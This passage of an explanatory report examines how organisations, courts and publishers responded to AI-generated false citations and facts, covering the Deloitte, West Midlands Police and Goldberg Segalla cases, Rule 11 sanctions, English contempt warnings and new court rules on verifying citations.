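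Deloitte also added a note on its use of AI, but the note covered only the code analysis, which the department had agreed to. It left out the citation formatting and the case summary, the two tasks that, as Rishniw understood it, Deloitte had linked to the errors. So Jacobs blamed the code analysis for the false references. Anyone who relied on the corrected report to explain the errors would probably have made the same mistake.

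### What Deloitte told its client

Deloitte had assured Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. On 8 September Rishniw wrote to Deloitte to say this was untrue. Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations, but nobody had told the department that AI had caused the errors. She asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money, which was less than a quarter of the contract's value.

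Deloitte's account of the checking also changed. In September it described a review that had missed some errors, but on 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The difference affects the remedy, because a firm needs a better review method if staff followed the process and still missed false references, but needs enforcement, more time for review or both if they skipped the process or cut it short.

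Gorton's letter appears in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review article copied on the blog Media Dragon. The article also reports that the partner in charge was leaving the firm. The department's secretary, Natalie James, believed Deloitte had disciplined staff but didn't know how many. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that "removing one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

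Finance also asked whether the affair counted as a "Significant Event". Since May 2023, the government's standard contracts have included a clause requiring suppliers to report such events. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for Senate hearings, explains that the clause covers adverse findings by legal or professional bodies and other matters that could damage the government's reputation. Deloitte argued in its September letter that neither the report nor the press coverage could have a material adverse effect as described in the contract. That argument is hard to reconcile with Rishniw's warning six days later that the errors created a reputational risk for the department.

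The other question was whether Deloitte had breached the Supplier Code of Conduct, which has been part of federal contracts since July 2024. Under the code, an agency can cancel the contract or order the supplier to put things right. On 27 October Finance asked Deloitte whether its investigators had been independent of the project team, whether other clients had raised similar concerns, and how it knew that other reports were sound. Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year. In December, Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

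There seems to be no public record of how that review ended, or of a ruling on the Significant Event question. According to Finance's briefing, its regular reports on consultancy contracts show no breaches of the code, but they cover only contracts worth A$2 million or more, so the welfare review would not appear in them. Since 17 November 2025, new procurement rules have required officials to consider a supplier's ethical conduct. The rules apply to misconduct in general and were not written specifically for AI.

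The same briefing describes a more complete investigation. In August 2024 Finance suspended a research company, McNair yellowSquares, from the panel of advisers through which the employment department later hired Deloitte. McNair commissioned an outside report, which blamed an employee who had acted against company policy. The company dismissed the employee, and its managing director resigned. It also introduced spot checks by supervisors and stricter data validation. Finance lifted the suspension after about a year.

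Errors in other Deloitte reports soon raised the question of how widespread the problem was. Fortune (2025) described potentially AI-generated errors in a 526-page health report that the government of Newfoundland and Labrador had released in May 2025, before the Australian errors came to light. In 2026 Western Australia found false references in a Deloitte report on merging three universities. Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, a summary of Guardian reporting. The report also added costs of $514 million and $145 million to get $399 million instead of $659 million, though nobody has established whether AI caused this mistake. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state demanded its $166,000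 back and suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa not to sell any tickets to Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters for a match in November. Such groups, which include the council, the police and others, advise on large public events. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but that match never took place.

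The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. Another person at the force told the inspectors that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. Cooke (2026) set out both accounts on 14 January in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary. By then Guildford had written to the committee to apologise, saying he had thought the match came from a Google search. He retired that month, and the force suspended its use of Copilot.

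The inspectors had collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews, including some with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. This let them compare the report with what the Dutch police remembered and had recorded. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, and he connects only the West Ham match with AI. The others include:

- The force reported that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.
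- The force described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, who was a Maccabi supporter.
- The force reported serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers. Official Dutch reports contained a single report of an assault on one driver.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, whereas automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. He lists eight errors, most of which made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous than the evidence justified. People made most of the eight without a chatbot, and removing Copilot would have prevented only one.

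The false match also can't explain the original ban, because the group had already advised it on 16 October, eight days before the written report. The report still mattered, because the group's chair had asked for reliable information for reconsidering the whole question. Some of its contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. A check by that unit might have caught the invented match and some of the exaggerations.

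Poor records limited what the inspectors could find out. Nobody had recorded the force's online meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Cooke therefore couldn't determine exactly what the Dutch had said. An investigator who has neither the prompt nor the answer from an AI search faces a similar problem and has to rely on the user's memory.

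Cooke stressed that he was inspecting how the force worked, not investigating the conduct of individuals. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, does that, and it opened its own inquiry in January. On 26 August 2026 the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to make sure that the report received enough scrutiny. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

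The IOPC says the 24 October briefing underpinned the ban, which doesn't fit easily with Cooke's chronology. The difference could matter in deciding how much harm the report did.

### How four law partners missed an invented case

Goldberg Segalla, the law firm that had loosened its AI policy, defended the Chicago Housing Authority in an Illinois court over the lead poisoning of two children in one of the authority's apartments. In January 2025 a jury awarded $24 million. In March the firm challenged the verdict in a motion that relied partly on a case called *Mack v. Anderson*. The firm presented it as a state Supreme Court decision but gave a reference to the reports of the lower appeal courts. A reader who knew the reporting system could have noticed the mismatch without looking anything up. The children's lawyer looked up the case and found that it didn't exist.

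*Jordan v. CHA* (2025), Judge Thomas Cushing's sanctions order in the Circuit Court of Cook County, traces the motion through the firm. Danielle Malaty drafted part of it with ChatGPT and sent her work to another partner, Daniel Woods. She knew ChatGPT could hallucinate but told the court she hadn't realised it could invent whole cases. A third partner, William O'Connell, who helped lead the firm's appeals group, ran the team that prepared the motion. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, gave the draft a "final look-through" for typos and factual accuracy. He told the judge that nobody expected him to check 58 cases. An assistant filed the motion using a template that already contained Mason's electronic signature.

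Malaty expected several layers of review after her, and Mason trusted the specialists before him. Suppose that each of three reviewers opens the cases half the time, independently of the others, and always spots a fake when they do. An invented case would then get past all three one time in eight. But if each reviewer leaves the cases for somebody else to check, every invented case gets through.

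The timing of the firm's policy change, which took effect on 12 March 2025, complicates matters further. Malaty began using ChatGPT on this lawsuit on 6 January, when she still needed approval, but Mason filed the motion on 17 March, five days after the change. In July he still told the judge that the firm prohibited AI and that he'd had no reason to suspect its use. If the reviewers didn't know about the change, they were relying on a safeguard that the firm had just removed.

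The firm's first explanation was also inadequate. In June it told the court that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the false citation to one attorney, whom it then dismissed. At a hearing on 17 July, Mason said three times that only one case was at issue. The children's lawyer then spent 59.5 hours checking the filings and found 14 places in the motion where real cases did not support the firm's claims. He also found another invented case, and about a dozen more false quotations and citations, in two earlier filings.

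Goldberg Segalla attributed only the two invented cases to AI, so the cause of most of the errors remains unknown. Cushing pointed out that Mason and his colleagues had 58 days to read the cases before the July hearing. He regarded their behaviour after the discovery as more serious than the original mistake.

Cushing ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* also reports that Malaty, who had used ChatGPT, received no sanction in this case. The state's version of Rule 11 applies only to the person who signs, and Cushing saw no need to deter her further because she had lost her job and taken ten hours of training. Woods and O'Connell, who had not signed either, paid nothing. Cushing also struck out the parts of the motion about other sources of lead and the size of the damages, so the client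 lost arguments because of its lawyers' mistakes.

### Blaming the signer or the system

The best argument for holding the signer responsible is that outsiders can't see who did what inside an office. Four partners handled the Chicago motion, and each could point to another who might have checked it. If trusting a colleague were a defence, a large firm could escape responsibility by spreading the work among enough people, but a lawyer working alone could not. The signer must answer to the court for the document, and can prevent the error by reading the cases or making sure somebody else has. Cushing accepted that Mason might not have been able to read all 58 cases, but thought he should at least have read the new, favourable one on the trial's central dispute over evidence.

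Those who argue for blaming the system worry that people will be punished for failures over which they had only limited control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame in this way. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but years of automated flying had given them little practice for such an emergency.

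How well the idea of a moral crumple zone fits a professional who relies on AI depends on how much control they had. Malaty could have looked up *Mack v. Anderson* in a legal database in a minute or so, and she was not dealing with an emergency. The police staff member had less control. They may have been careless with Copilot, but more senior people decided what went into the report and whether the intelligence unit would check it. The IOPC is also investigating some of those senior people, as one would hope if the aim is to avoid a moral crumple zone.

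Just culture is a policy of learning from honest mistakes and punishing only recklessness or concealment. The psychologist James Reason, who helped to popularise it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), recommends a substitution test, in which an investigator asks whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, replacing the person is unlikely to prevent a repeat. Mason might do fairly well on this test for his original mistake, since other busy senior partners probably sign long briefs that their colleagues have prepared. The investigator would then look at how the firm divided up the work.

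It would not help him with what he did next, which was to tell a judge three times that the problem was confined to one case, without reading the others. That is hard to describe as an honest mistake. Cushing's order partly follows the same reasoning, because his harshest criticism was for the conduct after the discovery. But Cushing also held that signing without a reasonable inquiry was itself a violation, however many other lawyers might have done the same.

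The substitution test is weak when an entire profession has become careless, because everyone in it can pass. The people harmed by a false citation are also entitled to expect more than the usual level of care in a busy office. In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that the line between an honest mistake and recklessness is rarely obvious, so a great deal depends on who draws it. An employer that draws the line has an interest in concluding that one employee was reckless and its own system was sound.

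Supporters of just culture also argue that fear of punishment makes people hide what investigators need to know. All three cases are consistent with this, because each organisation gave an incomplete or wrong account while its reputation or money was at stake. But they don't prove it, because Deloitte would have had commercial reasons to play down its errors even without the threat of a penalty, and Guildford said he had been mistaken.

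The two approaches are easier to combine if different people carry them out. A court or client can hold the signer responsible without waiting to learn everything about the office, while a separate inquiry finds out why the checks failed. International rules for air accident investigations follow this principle and make prevention their sole aim. The West Midlands case came close to this arrangement, as an inspectorate examined the force and a watchdog examined individuals. But somebody at the force told the inspectors about the Copilot search, and seven months later the watchdog announced that a staff member was under investigation over AI searches. Neither body has said whether this was the same person. Even so, the sequence may make police staff who use AI less willing to tell inspectors what went wrong.

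## Penalising the people who relied on false output

American federal judges usually rely on Rule 11 to hold the signer of a false filing responsible. The rule dates from 1938 and last changed in substance in 1993. Since 2023, judges have used it against lawyers who cited invented cases, with penalties ranging from a $250 fine to the loss of the client's case.

### How Rule 11 works

Anyone who signs a court document, files it or later argues from it promises the court, among other things, that to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An honest belief is not enough if the signer did nothing to test it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, said that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite, and so confirm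 that they exist.

The rule has been both weaker and harsher than it is now. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that the original version punished only deliberate bad faith, and judges hardly used it for forty years. In 1983 the Supreme Court introduced a test of reasonable inquiry and made penalties compulsory. Lawyers complained that this discouraged new legal arguments, so in 1993 the court made penalties optional again and gave offenders a chance to withdraw their filings.

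When an opponent complains, the process has four steps:

1. The opponent writes a separate motion that describes the violation and sends it to the other side, but does not yet file it.
2. The other side has 21 days, known as the safe harbour, to withdraw or correct the document. If it does, the opponent can't file the motion.
3. If nothing changes, the opponent files the motion, and the judge decides whether the signer's inquiry was reasonable.
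4. The judge may impose a penalty, which can include paying the opponent's legal fees.

A judge can also start the process with a show-cause order. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, another party's lawyer told Judge Katherine Polk Failla that a brief by Steven Feldman contained invented cases. In *Order*, Failla wrote that she was "dismayed" to learn that he might have used a large language model. She gave him until 10 July 2025 to explain why she should not strike the brief and punish him. This route has no safe harbour, so a lawyer can't end the matter by withdrawing the document. Any fine goes to the court, and Rule 11 does not let the judge award legal fees.

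On either route, the penalty must be no greater than needed to deter the offender and others in a similar position. A law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers sign. The judge can't fine a client for a lawyer's unsupported legal argument. The rule doesn't apply to discovery, when the parties demand evidence from each other.

Rodriguez lists 50 federal rulings on lawyers who filed hallucinated material. Judges, rather than opponents, initiated nearly all of them. The safe harbour may partly explain this, because a lawyer who withdraws the fake cases in time avoids a ruling.

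### Carelessness and bad faith

Federal appeals courts disagree about how blameworthy a lawyer must be before a judge can impose sanctions without a request from the other side. The committee that drafted the 1993 changes commented that show-cause orders would ordinarily be for conduct "akin to a contempt of court". Most appeals courts still ask only whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits treat the comment as a requirement. The Second Circuit goes further and requires subjective bad faith, because a lawyer who faces a show-cause order can't avoid sanctions by withdrawing the filing.

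The higher standard protected the lawyer David Schwartz in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). His client Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had given him three invented cases, and Schwartz filed them believing that a respected colleague had found them. The judge saw at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction. Under the ordinary standard, the judge could have punished Schwartz for not looking the cases up. Another New York judge followed the same reasoning in August 2025 and declined to fine a lawyer over three non-existent cases.

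A court can find bad faith without proof that the lawyer knew the cases were false. Failla's *Opinion and Order* of February 2026 relied on conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not finding out. Failla concluded that Feldman knew his way of using AI was likely to produce false citations. She had told him so by the time of his second filing. The Second Circuit's standard therefore protects lawyers mainly the first time they file false citations.

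The question of bad faith has made less difference than one might expect. Judges imposed Rule 11 penalties in 43 of the 50 rulings Rodriguez lists, and in at least two of the other seven they punished the lawyer under a different power. But the list can't show how many judges saw a false citation and issued no order because they doubted they could prove bad faith.

### From a $5,000 fine to losing the case

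The first well-known penalty was a small fine of $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers for a man suing an airline cited nine cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them mainly because they stood by the cases after they had reason to doubt them, and less because of the original mistake.

Most later fines were smaller still. Rodriguez's tables, which run to November 2025, include 31 cases with a fine. The median fine was $2,000, twelve were $1,000 or less, and none exceeded $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees were rarer and much larger. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases had to pay $85,567.75.

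Judge Anna Manasco decided in July 2025 that fines weren't working. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case about conditions in Alabama's prisons, a partner at the firm defending the state had added citations from ChatGPT to two routine motions, and five of the citations were false. The colleague who signed the motions had checked the partner's edits for style and facts but hadn't checked the citations, and the head of the practice group had only skimmed one of the motions. Manasco couldn't use Rule 11 because the motions concerned discovery, so she used the court's inherent power to control its own proceedings. This required her to find something close to bad faith, which she found in all three lawyers.

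Manasco did not fine the lawyers, but she publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, their colleagues, and the opposing lawyers and the judges in all their current cases. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) note in *Reasonable or Overreach?* that she did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had checked 2,400 citations in 330 filings without finding another fabricated one.

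In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute over a family winery in Oregon, the federal court both dismissed the plaintiff's claims and imposed fines and legal fees totalling $110,204.

Feldman's case shows how a lawyer can go from filing a bad brief to losing the whole case. Joel MacMull, who represented another of the defendants, emailed him on 22 June 2025 with a list of the errors and offered him time to tell the court himself. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected draft. MacMull refused and wrote to Failla on 26 June.

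Feldman's answer to the show-cause order quoted a sentence that it wrongly attributed to the *Mata* ruling. Failla found the sentence in an article about *Mata* on the website of Goldberg Segalla, a firm that a Chicago judge later sanctioned for citing an invented case. While waiting for his hearing, Feldman submitted a third document that cited another non-existent case, though he had cited the correct one in an earlier letter.

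Under oath, he said that he had found cases through Google, put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and never checked the citations himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinated, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

American courts treat ending a case as a last resort, and judges in New York weigh five factors before they do it. Failla found that all five counted against Feldman:

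- he had acted in bad faith;
- the other parties and the court had spent a lot of effort on his false citations;
- he had a pattern of misconduct and not a single lapse;
- he had never properly corrected it;
- he was likely to do it again.

She gave most weight to the pattern. In February 2026 she struck his filings and entered default judgment against his client, Affable, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. She left the amount of damages for later.

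National Law Review (2026) reports that in October Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work on the false citations. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, and Feldman objected that the work had been unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report such errors, but she cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. The California court in *Noland* had refused fees to lawyers who never reported the other side's fabrications, so the two decisions give lawyers a financial reason to look for false citations and report them.

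### The client who loses because of the lawyer

Affable had not written the briefs. Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision, *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, which holds that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. The reasoning is that clients choose their lawyers, so they should bear the risk of a bad one before the opposing party does. This makes some sense, because if a client could always start afresh after its lawyer misbehaved, the other side would face delay and another round of legal fees.

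But the result is hard to reconcile with the rest of Rule 11. A judge can't fine a client even $500 for a lawyer's invented precedent, yet a default judgment over the same precedent can expose the client to far larger damages. Failla drew on the court's inherent power as well as on Rule 11, so the limit on fines didn't prevent the outcome. She wrote that she had considered milder penalties, but she did not explain why removing Feldman and giving Affable time to hire someone else would have been inadequate.

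The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would now be to sue Feldman for malpractice. Affable may recover little, because a client usually has to prove that it would have won the original case with a competent lawyer, and most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. Feldman got a discount on $43,000 because of his limited means, so he is unlikely to be able to cover a trademark judgment himself.

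Some judges deliberately make the client bear a smaller loss. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), Michael Wilner, the retired judge who had nearly copied invented cases into an order, refused the evidence that the plaintiff's lawyers had requested in a brief that cited fake cases. He acknowledged that the plaintiff, Mrs Lacey, was not at fault, but reasoned that lawyers will stop filing fake law if it makes their clients lose. He also ordered the two law firms to pay about $31,000, none of which could come from her.

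Wilner's argument is strongest for lawyers who care about winning or expect their clients to sue them, and those lawyers are probably more careful already. It is weaker for someone like Feldman, who kept filing false citations while the judge was considering whether to strike his client's brief.

### Suspensions, and the English courts' approach

The threat to a lawyer's licence is often more serious than a fine. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge for lawyers suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, but he had to serve only 90 days if he completed his probation. Crabill had filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He realised before the hearing that they were doubtful, said nothing, and blamed an intern when the judge at the hearing asked about them. In March 2024, a federal court in Florida suspended another lawyer from practising before it for a year,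 partly for citing invented cases.

Appeals courts more often refer lawyers for possible discipline. In *Park v. Kim*, the Second Circuit fined nobody but referred the lawyer to its grievance panel, which can recommend discipline. A referral may not lead to a penalty, any penalty comes months or years later, and the public may never learn the result.

English judges can likewise order lawyers to pay costs or refer them to their regulator, and in more serious cases lawyers can face criminal penalties. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs. In the second, a solicitor had filed documents citing 18 non-existent cases that his client had found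 using AI.

The High Court listed penalties ranging from a public admonition, through costs orders and referral to a regulator, to proceedings for contempt of court. Deliberately putting false material before a court to pervert the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judges decided that the barrister's conduct had met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but they did not start any because she was very junior, there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her, and she had already been publicly criticised. They referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

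So the English court threatened harsher penalties than American judges usually do, but imposed lighter ones. It also treated other people as partly responsible for the barrister's inexperience. Rule 11 addresses that responsibility only indirectly, by making the firm share the blame.

### Penalties in scientific publishing

The chairs of the ICLR 2026 conference rejected every submission in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, and the USENIX Security chairs did the same in their first round. A researcher whose paper is rejected has to wait months for the next suitable conference. Checking the references would take much less time. Sakai and colleagues found a median of 39 references per paper, which would take a little over three hours to check at five minutes each.

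The preprint server arXiv bans authors for one year if a submission contains clear proof that nobody checked the AI's output, such as hallucinated references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026. After the ban ends, they can post a paper only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it.

Both penalties are quicker and more predictable than a judge's, but cruder. A student who ran the experiments and never saw the reference list is penalised as heavily as the co-author who pasted it in. There is also no close equivalent to a show-cause hearing, where people can explain what each of them did. Most references that checking programs flag turn out to be real, so authors could be wrongly banned unless someone first confirms the error by hand.

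When false references are found after publication, an editor has to choose between correcting the paper and retracting it. The dentistry journal that had cited a non-existent *Nature* paper issued a correction, which is reasonable for one garbled reference. A correction is harder to justify for the article on bowel surgery, which had 12 invented references out of 14, because replacing them would mean finding new evidence for claims that had none.

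### Whether a fine makes checking worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how little a typical fine changes the incentive to check. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a brief has 60 citations, that looking up each one takes five minutes, and that the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking the brief takes five hours and costs $1,500. A lawyer who cares only about money will check if

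$$p \times F > 1500$$

where $F$ is the penalty in dollars and $p$ is the chance of having to pay it if the brief goes out unchecked.

| Penalty | Amount | Checking is cheaper if the chance of the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A common fine | $1,000 | impossible |
| Median fine in Rodriguez's tables | $2,000 | 75% |
| *Mata* | $5,000 | 30% |
| Fee award in *Flycatcher* | $38,877.59 | 3.9% |
| *Couvrette* | $110,204 | 1.4% |

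A $1,000 fine alone can't give lawyers enough financial reason to check AI output, because even a lawyer who was certain to be fined would pay less for the fine than for the checking.

A penalty is also less likely than it looks, because the brief must contain a false citation, someone must notice it, and a judge must decide to act. If one unchecked brief in five contains a false citation, half of those come to light, and judges fine half of those lawyers, the chance of a fine is 5%. The fine would then have to exceed $30,000. Every fine in Rodriguez's tables was far below that, although two of the larger penalties since then were above it.

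Lawyers can lose more than the fine. One who bills 1,500 hours a year at $300 an hour would lose about $112,500 in billings during a three-month suspension, and even a 1.4% chance of that justifies the check. Damage to a reputation is harder to estimate in dollars, but a search for a sanctioned lawyer's name may bring up the order for years. This is probably why Manasco thought telling every client and judge would deter lawyers better than a fine. The client's loss also counts if the lawyer cares about it or expects to be sued.

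How lawyers bill also affects their incentive to check. A lawyer who charges by the hour can bill the client for the five hours and so loses nothing by checking. Lawyers are most tempted to skip checking when they charge a fixed fee, take a share of the winnings, or have more work than time.

All this assumes that the lawyer has thought about the risk. The lawyers in *Mata* said they had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Someone in that position sees no chance of a penalty, so a larger fine would not deter them. Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. If lawyers respond the same way, catching more false citations would deter them more than raising the fine.

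### Stricter rules or milder penalties

Rodriguez, who teaches at Brooklyn Law School, concludes that Rule 11 has failed to deter. He points out that false citations keep arriving despite *Mata* and dozens of later penalties, and he quotes judges who have come to the same view. He proposes four changes:

- The committee on civil rules should state what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. Lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and that the argument makes sense, and they could not hand this duty to a colleague or to software.
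- Judges who act on their own initiative should apply the ordinary test of reasonableness everywhere, which would end the bad-faith requirement in New York.
- The safe harbour should not cover non-existent authorities. Correcting them would reduce the penalty but no longer prevent it.
- Judges should be able to award legal fees when they raise the problem themselves.

His evidence for the failure is weaker than his proposals. According to a survey he cites, 54% of lawyers in private firms were using generative AI for at least one purpose at work by 2025. If far more lawyers use a tool, false filings can increase even as each lawyer becomes more careful. Testing whether fines deter would require the rate of false citations among AI-assisted filings, or a comparison between courts that punish heavily and courts that don't.

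The safe harbour is the most interesting of the four, because removing it has a drawback. The rule only stops a lawyer from filing a motion for sanctions, but Rodriguez argues that it forces her to keep quiet for 21 days. In his example, Hillary finds fake cases in a brief by her opponent, Hal, who escapes sanctions if he fixes the brief and may do it again. MacMull, however, wrote to Failla four days after his first email, without filing a motion for sanctions, and still recovered his fees.

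He recovered them because Failla found bad faith, which allowed payment on other legal grounds. If Feldman had merely been careless and had apologised at once, MacMull would probably have had to pay for investigating the fake cases himself. Rodriguez's amendment would help lawyers who expose ordinary carelessness. It would also give a lawyer who is warned privately less reason to withdraw fake cases immediately, since withdrawing them would no longer guarantee avoiding a penalty.

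Artigliere and Hamilton, a retired Florida judge and a law professor, think judges are already too harsh, and *Johnson v. Dunn* is their main example. Two of the three lawyers in that case did not know anyone had used ChatGPT. All three admitted the errors, the false citations did not misstate the law, and the other side lost only the time it took to point them out. Five days before that ruling, in *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois had responded to a similar brief with a $5,500 fine and a training course. In *Lacey*, Wilner had not even named the individual lawyers, although they had sent him a "corrected" brief that still contained invented material.

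Under one proposal, judges would rate each case high, medium or low on four matters: the harm done, how blameworthy each lawyer was, how quickly and honestly the lawyers put things right, and how much deterrence is needed. Low scores would lead to a correction, a course or an order to pay the other side's costs. Judges would reserve removal from the case and referral to the bar for high scores. Under this approach, the partner who used ChatGPT in *Johnson* would have received a heavier penalty than the colleagues who trusted him.

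Treating the three differently seems right, and a just culture separates honest mistakes from recklessness for the same reason. The argument from harm is less convincing, because a penalty based on the damage done depends partly on luck. The citations in *Johnson* did little damage because the opposing lawyers happened to look them up. Wilner came close to putting invented cases in a judicial order, but a lawyer whose fakes get that far has been no more careless than one whose opponent catches them the next day.

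Artigliere and Hamilton also argue that the known cases are few compared with the millions of documents filed each year, and that severe penalties will frighten lawyers away from useful tools. The known cases are indeed few, but nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered. Severe penalties could deter lawyers from using AI, though judges have mostly taken care to avoid this. Even Failla, who imposed one of the heaviest penalties so far, wrote that she did not oppose the use of AI for research and writing.

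The two sides disagree most sharply about the first few days after someone finds a fake case. Artigliere and Hamilton recommend a phone call, which is fast and cheap and keeps a single lapse from damaging a lawyer's reputation. Rodriguez wants the judge to know at once, because a quiet correction leaves no record and the next judge will mistake a second offence for a first. MacMull warned Feldman privately, set a short deadline, and then told the court. The warning would have been enough for a lawyer who had made only one mistake to correct the brief, and it delayed the report about Feldman by only four days.

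They disagree less about financial penalties. Artigliere and Hamilton list paying the other side's costs among their mildest penalties, and Rodriguez wants it available in every case. Such awards grow with the work that the false citations cause and pay the person who did the checking, but they have no effect when nobody checks the brief.

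## Turning errors into guidance and rules

A penalty applies to one lawyer, after a false citation has reached a court. Other lawyers change their habits only if they hear about the case and think the same could happen to them. Judges, bar associations and legislatures have therefore turned individual cases into general guidance and rules, ranging from non-binding remarks to statutes that apply to every lawyer in a state.

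### Warnings, ethics opinions and standing orders

A court can influence other lawyers most quickly by putting a warning in a judgment. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge who fined the lawyers wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. Other judges don't have to follow a remark like this. In *Ayinde*, the English High Court gave its warning more force by calling on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. The judges wrote that guidance alone had not been enough, and that in future cases the court would ask whether those leaders had acted.

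An ethics opinion explains how a profession's existing rules apply to a new situation. The American Bar Association issued its first on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion is partly a response to known errors, and mentions non-existent cases among the problems that had already arisen. It advises lawyers to check AI output independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and to review citations and correct errors before filing anything in court. But the association's opinions are not binding on the state authorities that license lawyers. New York's state bar is also a voluntary association, so its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, is advice too. The document includes separate guidelines on verification and disclosure.

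A standing order is a judge's own set of instructions, binding on everyone who appears before that judge. Other judges in the same court can set different requirements or none. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, issued a standing order on AI in May 2023, within days of the first national news reports about *Mata*. It required lawyers to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

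Several of Florida's judicial circuits, which are regional groups of trial courts, ordered people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the chief justice called these orders reasonable but complained of a "patchwork" of differing obligations. On 28 May 2026 the court replaced them with a statewide rule (SC2026-0673), which took effect on 15 June. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026) then withdrew the AI order that the circuit had made earlier that year.

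### What a signature promises under the new court rules

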